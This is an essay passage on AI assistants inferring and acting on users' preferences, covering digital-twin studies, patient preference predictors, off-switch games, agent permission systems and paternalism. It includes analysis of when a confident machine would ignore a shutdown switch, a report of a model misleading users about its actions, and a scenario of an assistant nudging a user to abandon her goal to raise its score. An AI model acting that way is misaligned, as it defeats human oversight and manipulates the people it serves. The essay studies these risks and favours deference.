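*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known early test. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their childhood, family, work and views on current issues. The researchers gave each transcript, about 6,500 words on average, to a language model and told it to imitate the participant. The participants and the model then answered the same questions, including 177 from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and behaviour. Two weeks later, the participants answered the same questions again.

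The models picked the same survey answer as the person they imitated 68.85 per cent of the time. The participants repeated their own earlier answers only 81.25 per cent of the time, so Park and colleagues reported that the models were 85 per cent as accurate as the participants.

It makes sense to compare a model's accuracy with how consistently people repeat their own answers, because some answers would have been different on another day. But a model can be more accurate than people are consistent. If Maya gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90 per cent of the time, two of her answers will agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while a model that always predicted her usual answer would be right 90 per cent of the time.

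The ratio also doesn't show how well a model could do without any information about the person. Suppose a twin predicts 70 per cent of Maya's answers and she repeats herself 80 per cent of the time, which gives a ratio of 88 per cent. If always guessing the most common answer to each question would have been right 68 per cent of the time, the twin has gained only 2 of the 12 points between that baseline and Maya's own consistency. If the baseline were 40 per cent, the twin would have gained 30 of a possible 40 points.

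Park and colleagues have since revised the paper, using Claude Opus 5.5 as the model. Given only the interview, the model matched 69.4 per cent of survey answers. Always guessing the most common answer matched 59.3 per cent, and participants repeated their own answers 79.5 per cent of the time. The model's score is now 87 per cent when divided by the participants' own consistency, but guessing the most common answer would score 75 per cent. The interview closed half the gap between the most common answer and the person's own consistency. Adding people's answers to other surveys raised accuracy by about three more points, which closed roughly two-thirds of the gap in total.

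Park and colleagues examined the source of this gain. Participants stated the answer to about one survey question in ten during their interviews and gave a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. Someone who mentions being a full-time student, for example, probably has no workplace supervisor.

Participants' choices in economic games with real payments, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger, were harder to predict than their opinions. On a scale from 0 to 1, predicting the average choice for every participant was off by 0.28. The models were off by 0.27 to 0.29, whatever data they had, and participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. Two-hour interviews about participants' lives improved predictions of what they said about themselves, but not of their choices in these games.

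### Twins that resemble everyone

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides a public dataset for tests of this kind. Over four sessions totalling about two and a half hours, 2,058 Americans answered more than 500 questions on subjects such as personality, reasoning and economic choices. Each participant's AI twin received most of their answers and had to predict the rest, which came from classic experiments on biases and a study of what people would buy at various prices. The twins scored 71.72 per cent, with partial credit for close predictions. Random guessing scored 59.17 per cent, and participants' own answers when asked again scored 81.72 per cent.

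Random guessing is a weak baseline. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, predicted each participant's answer with the average of everyone else's answers to the same question. This average beat the twins by 1.1 to 2.9 points in all four public datasets they examined. The table shows two of those results beside the survey result of Park and colleagues. Scores can't be compared between rows because the studies measured accuracy differently.

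| Test | Model with the person's data | Prediction that ignores the person | The person, asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers, Park and colleagues, interview only | 69.4% | 59.3% (commonest answer) | 79.5% |
| Held-back questions, Toubia and colleagues, recalculated by Ahn and colleagues | 72.7% | 75.6% (average answer) | 81.6% |
| 19 new studies of the same people, recalculated by Ahn and colleagues | 75.8% | 76.9% (average answer) | Not measured |

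In the 19 new studies, reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), the same participants returned to answer questions on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing news. A twin given all of a person's earlier answers scored 74.8 per cent. A model given only 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and religion, scored 74.6, and a model told nothing about the person scored 73.4. The full twins' answers were closer to those of the model told nothing than to those of the people they represented.

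The twins did better at telling people apart. For each question, the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's answers averaged 0.20, compared with 0.145 for the demographic version. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen while accuracy stays the same. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate something 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. The demographic version predicts 3 for both. The twins predict 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order, but each prediction is still one point off.

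To check whether the remaining error is noise that no model could predict, Ahn and colleagues looked only at how far each person's answer differed from the average. About 61 per cent of the variation in these differences was stable when people answered the same questions again, a median of four weeks later. Most of the stable part was specific to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do and coriander less. People's earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 per cent of this question-specific part, while the twins recovered about 10 per cent. A twin of Maya might therefore reflect that she is conscientious but miss that she enjoys anatomy and can't stand pharmacology.

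The personal data contained more information than the twins used. In the dataset by Toubia and colleagues, a simple statistical model that also learned from other participants' answers to the same questions explained about 15 per cent of the differences between people, while the language model explained 5 per cent. Further training on people's answers made two of the language models worse at predicting what was specific to a person.

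Richer conversation doesn't seem to fix this. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed homeowners about buying windows and doors and had digital twins predict their ratings of one company's adverts. Twins given the interview scored about 74 per cent, and those given only demographics scored about 73. People spoke for nearly twice as long when an AI interviewer asked follow-up questions as when the questions were fixed, but this didn't make the twins more accurate. Including the person's reaction to another advert of the same kind did improve the predicted ratings.

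An assistant would more often work from what people write than from interviews. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's personality scores from their text. In many set-ups the predictions stayed close to a typical person's scores, so the average error was low even though the predictions captured little about the individual. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

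Park and colleagues got better results, perhaps partly because they used a newer model. Deng and colleagues suggest another reason, that the interviews covered many of the same areas of life as the survey. Park and colleagues had removed duplicated questions, but the subjects still overlapped. This explanation fits the finding by Ahn and colleagues that their twins recovered far more about individuals on questions about policies than on other questions. A model seems to predict a person well when it has evidence close to the question, and otherwise to fall back on the average. Maya's assistant could predict which evening she would pick for a study session from the last ten she picked, but it would have much less evidence for predicting whether she would take a job in another city.

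### How well families predict

Doctors were acting on patients' inferred wishes long before digital twins existed. When a patient is unconscious or has advanced dementia, someone else must decide whether to start dialysis or restart the heart. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* reports that few patients have left written instructions, and that those instructions often don't fit the situation. Most American states therefore have doctors turn to a relative or another chosen person, who must make the decision the patient would have made, a legal standard called substituted judgment.

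Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their 2006 review of 16 studies, which covered 2,595 pairs of patients and stand-ins. Patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations, for example if they were in a coma after a stroke and their heart stopped. The stand-ins, predicting these answers separately, were right about 68 per cent of the time. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that they did better when the scenario involved the patient's current health (79 per cent) than when it involved dementia (58 per cent). Patients might have changed some of their answers if asked again, so not every mismatch is necessarily a misjudgement by the stand-in.

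Stand-ins the patient had chosen were no more accurate than those picked by law, and doctors were less accurate than either. Discussing treatment beforehand didn't improve accuracy overall, although *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with markedly better predictions.

Part of the error comes from people using themselves as a guide. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships what they would choose at the end of life and what their partner would choose. Participants expected their partners to decide much as they would. That assumption is a reasonable starting point for a couple who share a religion or a view of hospitals, but it produces wrong predictions where they differ.

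Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a rule based on what Americans in general want, which used no information about the patient. It predicts that people want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 per cent chance that they will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that otherwise they don't. Many scenarios didn't give odds, so the researchers had some freedom in deciding how the rule applied to words such as "unlikely". In the scenarios where they could compare the rule with the stand-ins, who knew the patient, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and the stand-ins 78.4 per cent.

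### A statistical stand-in

Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed this in 2014 as a "patient preference predictor". *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how it would work. Researchers would survey large numbers of people about their background, values, experience of illness and treatment wishes. When a patient could not decide, a doctor would enter the patient's characteristics, and the program would estimate how likely such a person was to want the treatment.

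A predictor can be as accurate as families on average but much worse for patients with unusual preferences. One survey cited by Shalowitz and colleagues found that 75 per cent of adults would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Among 100 patients with the same split of views, a rule that predicts refusal for everyone would be right about 75 and wrong about all 25 who want treatment. If relatives were also right 75 per cent of the time, equally often for both groups, they would have the same overall accuracy but would be right about roughly 19 of those 25.

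Adding characteristics such as religion would help if they distinguished the 25 from the 75. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) go further and propose training a language model on material from the individual patient, such as earlier treatment decisions. They argue that its predictions would reflect the patient's own values and reasons, while the original predictor relies on other people's.

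The twin experiments are relevant to this proposal, although they dealt with surveys and adverts, not life support. They suggest that a patient's earlier treatment decisions would be valuable, because they are close to the question, and that years of ordinary emails might add little to what age and religion already predict. When a personalised model gives the average answer, this is also harder to notice than with a plain rule, because the model answers in the patient's own style. Its errors may also be more common for some groups than others. Peng and colleagues found twins more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate politics. Park and colleagues found smaller gaps in accuracy by education and income when the model had interviews and surveys than when it had demographics, but a larger gap by religious attendance, which could matter a good deal at the end of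 life.

Another objection is that the data predate the illness. Someone who says at fifty that they would never accept a ventilator might accept one at seventy, and people adapt to illness in ways they don't foresee. The accuracy studies can't show how often this happens, because they compare predictions with what people said about imagined situations. Defenders can reply that a relative's memory and a written directive are out of date in the same way. A predictor could even have an advantage, since its surveys could include people who have lived through the illness. But using their answers would give weight to a view the patient never held, which brings back the earlier problem of whether a person's past or possible later self should count.

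Many critics think accuracy matters less than the difference between a prediction and a decision. When Maya refuses an operation, her refusal binds the surgeon even if it surprises everyone, but a forecast that she would refuse does not. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* makes a related distinction between the factual question of what the patient would have chosen and the ethical question of whether doctors ought to do it. Better data help only with the factual question.

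The best reply is that an unconscious patient can't decide anything, so doctors must either choose between predictions of the patient's wishes or decide on some other basis. Medical judgement often can't settle the matter. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* points out that in many of these cases no treatment is clearly best, and the choice depends on how the patient would weigh the risks against the benefits. Shalowitz and colleagues also suggest that people could say in advance whether they want a relative or a predictor to guide their care, so that doctors would be following the patient's own instruction.

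Patients seem open to preference predictors, with earlier research finding strong support among them, according to *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*. The paper also reports interviews with 26 surrogates, people who had made medical decisions for someone else. Twenty-one supported the idea but wanted the surrogate to control how the prediction was used. Some worried that hospitals would use it to deny expensive care. The other five wouldn't use a predictor because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient, not on what the patient would have chosen.

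In medicine, the justification for acting on a prediction depends on there being nobody to ask. Maya's assistant can usually message her, so this justification rarely applies.

### Forecasting a lapse

The five who set aside the patient's likely choice thought that people can choose badly. Twin studies cannot measure this, because they count any match with the person as correct, even when the person made a mistake. The participants studied by Toubia and colleagues showed nearly all the classic biases in the first sessions and again in the last. Twin studies therefore treat a repeated mistake as part of the stable behaviour that a good twin should reproduce.

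The twins often failed to reproduce people's choices. One task had people guess repeatedly between a likelier and a less likely outcome. If one comes up 70 per cent of the time, always guessing it wins 70 per cent of rounds, while guessing it 70 per cent of the time wins 58 per cent. The twins always chose the better strategy, but only about 30 per cent of people did. In another task, people imagined a flu that had a 10 per cent chance of killing anyone who caught it, and a vaccine that prevented the flu but had a 5 per cent chance of killing anyone who took it. About 45 per cent of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4 per cent of the twins.

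Peng and colleagues found that twins lean towards the answer their underlying model would give anyway, so a difference between Maya and her twin is no evidence that Maya has made a mistake. Some people who refused the vaccine may have miscalculated, while others may have thought it worse to die from something they chose than from something that happened to them. A twin that predicted all the refusals perfectly would not distinguish between these groups, and a doctor relying on it would withhold the vaccine from both.

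Maya's twin could likewise predict that she will skip Wednesday's study session. The prediction would be equally accurate whether she needed a night off or was annoyed with herself on Thursday morning.

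## Deciding whether to act, ask or leave alone

If the assistant predicts that Maya will skip Wednesday's study session, it could block the video site without telling her, ask whether she wants it blocked, or do nothing. The best option depends on how likely she is to approve of the block, how much harm a mistake would do, and how much a question would bother her.

### What a question is worth

Let p be the assistant's estimate of the probability that Maya would endorse blocking videos on weekday evenings. Suppose a block she endorses is worth 10 to her, one she doesn't endorse costs her 30, and answering a question costs her 1 in attention. Leaving her alone is worth 0. If the assistant acts unasked, the expected value is

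10p − 30(1 − p) = 40p − 30

If it asks and does what she says, it blocks the site only when she endorses the block, so asking is worth 10p − 1. At p = 0.8, acting is worth 2 and asking is worth 7. Asking beats leaving her alone once p is above 0.10, and it beats acting until p reaches about 0.97. The range is wide because acting unasked saves her one unit of trouble and risks thirty. Acting is better than asking only when

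(1 − p) × cost of a mistake < cost of asking

So far we have assumed that Maya's answer is perfectly reliable. Suppose instead that it matches what she would endorse only 90 per cent of the time, because she is distracted or wants to seem diligent. At p = 0.8, the assistant then blocks the site rightly in 72 per cent of cases and wrongly in 2 per cent, so asking is worth 7.2 − 0.6 − 1 = 5.6. That is still much better than the 2 from blocking without asking. But asking is now best only when p is between 0.33 and 0.93, a smaller range than before, because a less reliable answer is less useful.

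When an action can't be undone, a mistake causes a larger loss. The table shows how sure the assistant must be before acting without asking is the better choice, if asking always carries a loss of 1 and the answer is reliable.

| Step | Cost of a mistake | Probability needed to act unasked |
|---|---|---|
| A block Maya can lift with one tap | 2 | 0.50 |
| A block that lasts all evening | 30 | 0.97 |
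| Withdrawing her from the course, with no way back for a year | 300 | 0.997 |

An unreliable answer also matters more when a step is hard to undo. At p = 0.8 and 90 per cent reliability, asking once about the withdrawal is worth 7.2 − 6 − 1 = 0.2, hardly better than leaving her enrolled. If the assistant asks on two different days and acts only after two yeses, the value rises to about 3.9, assuming her errors on the two days are unrelated. If she is discouraged all week, a second answer that week adds little information, and the assistant should wait longer before asking again.

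Doing nothing can also be irreversible. Suppose registration for Maya's exam closes at midnight, she is at work with her phone off, and the fee is refundable. An assistant with access to her account should probably register her and tell her at once, because waiting for an answer could set her back a year, whereas she could undo a mistaken registration by requesting a refund.

The weak point of the calculation is p. An assistant that claims to be right 97 per cent of the time needs a long record to support the claim. If it were right exactly 97 per cent of the time, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of getting 100 guesses in a row right. By the usual statistical standard, it therefore needs roughly 100 cases without an error to make that threshold credible, and about 900 for the threshold of 0.997. It could build up such a record by archiving Maya's newsletters, but it will never have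 one for withdrawing her from courses. Success with newsletters is poor evidence about courses, since digital twins did badly at predicting answers to questions unlike those they had data on.

Someone also has to choose the values 10, 30 and 1. If a company put the harm to Maya of a wrongly blocked evening at only 5, its assistant would act without asking whenever p was above 0.8, and observing her evenings would not reveal that the 5 was wrong.

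### Machines that don't know the goal

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2016 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, builds this reasoning into a general model called an assistance game. A person and a machine both act, and both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The machine starts with probabilities for the possible reward functions and revises them as it watches the person. Ordinary preference inference estimates the reward function first and then acts on the estimate. In an assistance game, the machine can watch, ask or help, and it chooses the option with the highest expected value for the person.

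People who know a machine is learning from them should therefore sometimes act differently than they would on their own. In the 2016 paper's example, a person makes two items, and then a robot makes either 90 paper clips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Say the person values a staple at 0.51 and a clip at 0.49. Without the robot, they would make two staples, worth 1.02. But the robot would infer a strong preference for staples from that choice and make 90 more, for a total of about 47. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, and the total is 51. Maya might likewise benefit from turning down a video she would enjoy, as in the model of teaching an algorithm by refusal, but only if she knows how the assistant will interpret that.

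It also follows that a machine can do useful work before it knows exactly what the person wants. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) describes a simulated kitchen robot that doesn't yet know which pie filling its user wants. It makes the dough while it waits to find out, because every pie needs dough. Maya's assistant could hold a free, cancellable seat at the library on Saturday before asking whether she wants to study there.

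*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by the same four researchers as the 2016 paper, examines when such a machine would let a person stop it. The machine is considering an action whose value to the person, U, is uncertain. It can go ahead, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. A person who knows U and chooses perfectly will allow the action when U is positive and press the switch when it is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. This is never less than the average of U, which is the value of going ahead, or zero, which is the value of switching off. It is strictly greater than both whenever the machine assigns some probability to U being positive and some to it being negative.

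With Maya's numbers and p at 0.8, going ahead is worth 2, switching off is worth 0 and waiting is worth 8. This is the earlier calculation with nothing subtracted for asking. The machine defers because her decision gives it information it lacks, not because the model rewards obedience.

The argument therefore weakens as the machine becomes confident. If p is 1, waiting and going ahead are both worth 10, so the machine has no reason to wait. If people also make mistakes, waiting becomes the worse choice. At p = 0.99, with people who are right 90 per cent of the time, going ahead is worth 9.6 and waiting about 8.9, so the machine should ignore the switch. The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called this the problem of fully updated deference. Once a machine has learned all it can from people, their objections no longer give it a reason to stop. A personal assistant would therefore defer less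 as it collected more data about its user, even if the data had not made it more accurate.

A wrong model of the person does more damage. Suppose Maya's assistant puts p at 0.9 and wrongly assumes that she has strong present bias. It expects her to refuse the block at eight in the evening 70 per cent of the time even if she would endorse it on reflection, and 95 per cent of the time if she wouldn't. When she refuses, p falls only to 0.87, and the assistant calculates that blocking the site is still worth 4.8. If it had treated her answer as 90 per cent reliable, p would have fallen to 0.5 and blocking would have been worth −10. In both cases the assistant asks her and takes her answer into account, but in the first it gives her refusal little weight because it expected her to refuse either way. Because the wrong model comes from the designers, no number of refusals on similar evenings is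 sure to correct it.

Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) makes the general point with examples in which a programmer's error in the set of possible reward functions removes the machine's reason to obey a shutdown command. It concludes that a safe system should follow such commands even if most of its model is wrong. *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when people make mistakes, a robot that infers what they want can do better than one that follows orders literally. But that advantage can disappear when the robot's model leaves out something people care about, as an assistant's model does if it has never heard about Maya's sick mother. The paper suggests that robots should err towards obedience.

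For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in tiny worlds, because the machine has to plan while keeping track of every goal the person might have. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw et al., 2025) scaled the approach up to an assistant that helps someone build a house in the game Minecraft without seeing the plan, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant extends AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by searching ahead, with a neural network that predicts the person's next action and the likely reward. It outperformed assistants trained by imitation or standard reinforcement learning, and people who built with it needed significantly fewer actions to finish.

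This is good evidence that the mathematics can work beyond toy examples, but Minecraft is an easy setting. The builder has a definite plan from the start, anyone can remove a misplaced block, and every placed block is evidence about the plan. Maya's plan may change, some mistakes would last, and on 24 of her 30 evenings her actions pointed away from her stated goal.

### What Muse and dots may do unasked

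Meta and OpenAI sort actions by type in their settings and don't ask users how bad a mistake would be. Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent* reports that Muse can complete "low-risk" tasks without approval but checks before sending an email or completing a purchase. According to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), purchases need approval every time. For other tasks, users can let Muse take steps without asking and choose how long that permission lasts.

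A separate system called Sentinel enforces the limits. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes how Sentinel allows each action Muse proposes, blocks it or refers it to the user. Tarek Sheasha, a Meta vice-president, writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026) that the agent can't override Sentinel. This answers part of Carey's worry, because the check doesn't depend on Muse understanding its user correctly, but it leaves open what counts as low risk. Muse's default setting is to "ask for some actions". Engadget's *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse* points out that this relies on Meta's AI to tell which actions are safe, so cautious users may want to switch to "always ask".

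Dots have tighter limits when they do background research between tasks: they can only read information and save private notes. The Custom Rules that users write for their dot can't lift these limits, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*. For other actions, the rules set which ones a dot may take alone, which need approval and which it may never take, as Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026) reports. Changing a password or permanently deleting data needs explicit consent, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push*, and so does each purchase through ChatGPT's built-in wallet.

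Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* describes a tester's dot that found its owner had forgotten to bill a publication for an article. The dot prepared the invoice, asked whether to send it, and sent it once the owner agreed. Like the robot with the dough, it did the reversible part first, which made the question easy to answer.

Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* suggests rules for cases that OpenAI's defaults may miss. One is that a budget limits spending but doesn't authorise a purchase. Another is that approval of one message doesn't cover later ones. Both guard against an assistant using a permission for a purpose the user never had in mind. This can also happen across products, because dots share their app permissions with the rest of ChatGPT. If Maya once let ChatGPT read her email to find a receipt, her dot can read it too.

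Meta plans to relax Muse's checks over time. Vishal Shah, its vice-president of AI products, told The Indian Express (2026) that purchases and anything sent on a user's behalf will always need explicit approval. Other permissions start out conservative, and as Muse comes to understand the user, "it might decide whether to ask each time or act on its own". Users can override it at any time. Shah explained that unexpected actions are alarming but constant questions are annoying. OpenAI similarly reported in December that dots had become less likely to ask for permission a user had already given, while still checking before important actions.

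Meta in effect expects p to rise as Muse learns. That is reasonable for restaurant bookings, which are frequent and easy to correct. But much of what Muse learns will come from approvals, and people may not read what they approve. Techlicious cites Anthropic's finding that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93 per cent of permission prompts, which the company says leads to "approval fatigue". If Maya taps yes 93 per cent of the time whatever the question, then at p = 0.8 asking her is worth 0.93 × 2 − 1, or about 0.9, which is less than the 2 from acting without asking. Worse, an assistant that counted each tap as evidence of what she wants would raise its estimate of p without learning anything.

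The 93 per cent approval rate doesn't prove that people had stopped paying attention, because careful reviewers would approve just as often if 93 out of 100 proposed steps were sensible. Companies could tell the two cases apart by checking how often people later undo something they approved, and it would be sensible to do that before loosening any controls.

Approval also protects people only if the request describes the action truthfully. The day before dots launched, OpenAI shelved a more powerful model because, according to Business Standard, it had shown a high willingness to mislead users about its actions. In the off-switch game, the person knows what the action is worth, but someone who approves a misleading summary doesn't, so their approval doesn't show whether they want the real action.

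These permissions cover money, accounts and messages to other people, where mistakes are visible and someone may sue. Few decisions about Maya's evenings fall into those categories. Reminding her of the exam, putting a film at the top of a list or suggesting dinner at her desk spends no money and contacts no one else, so the assistant would probably class each as low risk. Over a year, they could together matter more to her than any purchase.

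### What the companies tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published more detailed rules on what their models owe users. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to consider what a person asks for, the goal behind the request, their right to make decisions about their own life, and their wellbeing. It also wants Claude to weigh people's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and it criticises technology that serves people's short-term wants but harms their long-term interests. Anthropic considers reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, which is close to Frankfurt's standard.

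Anthropic also tries to keep this concern from becoming control, and describes paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. When someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally favour their autonomy. On long tasks, it should look for ways to keep working without waiting for people, such as making its choices easy to reverse, and should be most willing to pause just before a destructive step. This is consistent with the arithmetic, in which asking is most worthwhile when a mistake would do the most damage.

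OpenAI's Model Spec describes the assistant as a tool for empowering people and aims for as much user autonomy as safety allows. The model should follow the intention behind a request as well as its wording, but it shouldn't adopt goals beyond those its instructions imply. In September 2025, OpenAI added that agents working for long periods should act within a scope agreed with the user, which covers what they may do, what side effects are acceptable and when they must check back. The Model Spec also tells models not to flatter people and, since October 2025, to support users' relationships with other people rather than encourage emotional reliance on the assistant.

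If Maya asks only for a film, Anthropic's rules give Claude some reason to consider how she is doing, and a light mention of the exam might be appropriate. Under OpenAI's rules, the exam matters mainly if she has made it part of the task, for example by asking for help to pass in June. OpenAI's approach is less likely to produce unwanted concern, but more likely to leave out something she would have been glad to hear. Neither company's rules would support blocking the site after she had said no.

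Both sets of rules leave the hard judgement to the model. Anthropic wants Claude to care about people's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic, and these aims conflict exactly when people's actions differ from their plans. Neither document applies to Muse, which runs on Meta's own models.

### Overriding a present wish

Philosophers have argued over the same conflict since at least John Stuart Mill, who wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to compel them. Mill allowed an exception when someone is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe and there is no time to warn them. We may then pull them back, because they don't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, and they know it, we may warn them but should let them cross.

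Joel Feinberg developed the distinction between soft and hard paternalism. Soft paternalism permits interference when ignorance, confusion or compulsion means a choice isn't voluntary enough to count as the person's own, or when someone needs to be stopped for long enough to find out whether their choice is voluntary. Hard paternalism permits overriding a choice that is informed and voluntary. Many people who reject hard paternalism accept soft paternalism, which would let Maya's assistant do a lot. It could stop her from registering for the wrong exam, or hold a payday loan application for an hour while it showed her the credit union's rate.

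Maya's tiredness is not enough to bring the 24 evenings under soft paternalism. Tiredness impairs most people's choices a little, and a rule that let software overrule anyone who was tired would apply to much of the adult population every night. Feinberg varied the standard, requiring more voluntariness when a choice is riskier or harder to reverse. An evening of videos is neither risky nor hard to reverse, so by his test her choice should stand. She might lose a career over two hundred such evenings, but no single evening would cause that, so the loss is hard to prevent by judging each choice separately.

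Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's libertarian paternalism is meant to avoid the conflict by changing how options are presented without removing any. The assistant could put a study session in Maya's calendar on Wednesdays and let her delete it with one tap. A wrong guess would do little harm, so p need not be high. But the default isn't neutral, because people tend to leave defaults alone, like the third of Meta's users who kept their like counts hidden.

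Sarah Conly defends hard paternalism in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She thinks people reason so badly about some things, above all smoking, that letting them choose defeats their own aims, and that a government may then rule the option out. Her case is strongest where the harm is grave and nearly everybody would regret it, as with not wearing a seat belt. It depends on the ban doing more good than harm and on knowing what people's aims are. An assistant deciding whether to intervene in one person's evenings has no large harm to prevent and no settled aim to go by. The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman make a more general objection in *Escaping Paternalism* (2020). They argue that planners would need to know how strong each person's biases are and how those biases interact, and that outsiders don't have this knowledge. The difficulty of inferring present bias from Maya's evenings is an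 example.

Better inference would weaken those objections, but another would remain even if the assistant were right. Suppose Maya would certainly be happier, richer and, by her own later account, grateful if the assistant blocked the site tonight, and she says no. In *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (2012), Daniel Groll distinguishes between giving her refusal great weight as evidence of what is good for her and treating it as settling the matter because it is her evening. The calculation treats her refusal only as evidence. Her answer changes p, but if p remains high enough, the result still favours blocking the site. On Seana Shiffrin's account of paternalism (2000), this is insulting because someone substitutes their own judgement for hers over something that is rightly hers to control.

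A separate rule seems better than adding a large penalty to the calculation for overruling a refusal. With a penalty of 1,000 units, the assistant would almost never overrule Maya, but a large enough estimated benefit could still justify it. Under the rule, a clear refusal within her own affairs is final however high p is, unless she is in immediate danger or can't understand the choice. The assistant can then rely on the calculation when deciding how to use the discretion she has given it, including when to ask again. The rule still allows some help she didn't ask for. If Maya has told the assistant to look after her bills, it can dispute an overcharge because she gave it that authority, but she hasn't given it any over her evenings.

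### Commitments people set for themselves

Maya could give the assistant that authority, for example by telling it on Sunday to block videos from eight until half past nine on Mondays and Wednesdays until the exam, even if she asks it to unblock them. No one else would then be overriding her judgement. Ulysses made the same arrangement when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely.

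Some people want to restrict their own later choices, and some benefit from it. In a 2006 study, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered customers of a Philippine bank a savings account that locked their money until a date or an amount they had chosen. Twenty-eight per cent accepted, though the account paid no extra interest. After a year, average savings had risen by 81 percentage points more among customers offered the account than in the comparison group.

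Commitments can also backfire. *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2020) studied another Philippine savings product, in which customers promised regular deposits and chose their own penalty for missing them. Average savings rose considerably, but 55 per cent of those who signed up defaulted and paid the penalty. John's best explanation is that they chose penalties too weak to keep them saving, because they only partly understood their lack of self-control. An assistant with a record of Maya's missed trains and abandoned calendar entries might help her choose a commitment she would keep, or warn her that the one she wants is likely to fail.

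The assistant must still decide what to do when Maya asks it on Wednesday to lift the block. Obeying at once would make her commitment nearly useless, but refusing would hold her to a promise against her present will, as the wife in Parfit's story would have had to do. Psychiatrists face a similar problem when patients write directives asking to be treated during a future episode even if they refuse at the time. In a 2021 survey led by Tania Gergel, 82 per cent of the 565 people with bipolar disorder whose written answers the researchers analysed endorsed the idea, most of them because illness distorts their thinking in a definite, recognisable way. Wanting a video after a long shift isn't like that, so Maya's Sunday instruction should have less power over her on Wednesday than such a directive has over a patient in crisis.

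A delay is probably the best compromise. Like the next-day delay on app limits in the phone experiment, it would let Maya decide, but not in the moment of temptation. Her assistant could lift the block the next morning or after twenty minutes, and at once if she said it was an emergency. It should agree the delay with her on Sunday, give the commitment an end date, and cancel it if she asks on another calm Sunday. This still gives some weight to what Maya wants on Sunday, when she doesn't have to do the studying, but she would at least have chosen how much.

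## Acting without reshaping what the person wants

The delay Maya and her assistant agree on protects her plan from one evening's temptation, but the assistant influences both the plan and the temptation. It chooses when to mention the exam, which films to put at the top of the list and how to describe a session she skipped. After a year, it will have partly shaped the Sunday preferences it is trying to infer. Preferences also change without AI, as people age or their circumstances shift, but here the system that gets credit for satisfying Maya's preferences can also change them.

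Suppose the company scores the assistant by how many evenings Maya calls satisfactory. While she wants the certificate, she is satisfied with the 6 evenings she studies and perhaps 4 of the evenings she watches videos, or 10 out of 30. Helping her study more would raise the score slowly. The assistant could also remark now and then that she works hard and that many people do well without another qualification. If she gave up the goal, she would call all 30 evenings satisfactory, even though she spent them as before. Training that tries many ways of talking to people and keeps the ones that score well could produce this behavior without anyone at the company intending it.

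### A model in which preferences can move

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case. Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. During training, the assistant has learned that soothing people's worries about their health satisfies them more than urging them to eat well. It soothes Alice, who goes back to fast food and is truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her when she gave the instruction.

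The usual model of machine decision-making consists of situations, actions, the chances that an action leads from one situation to another, and a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with one for each cognitive state the person might be in. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person judges things, such as beliefs and moods, and the machine's actions can change it. Each action then has several values, because the person would judge it differently in each state. If no way of acting is best under every reward function, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous, meaning that someone has to decide which reward function counts.

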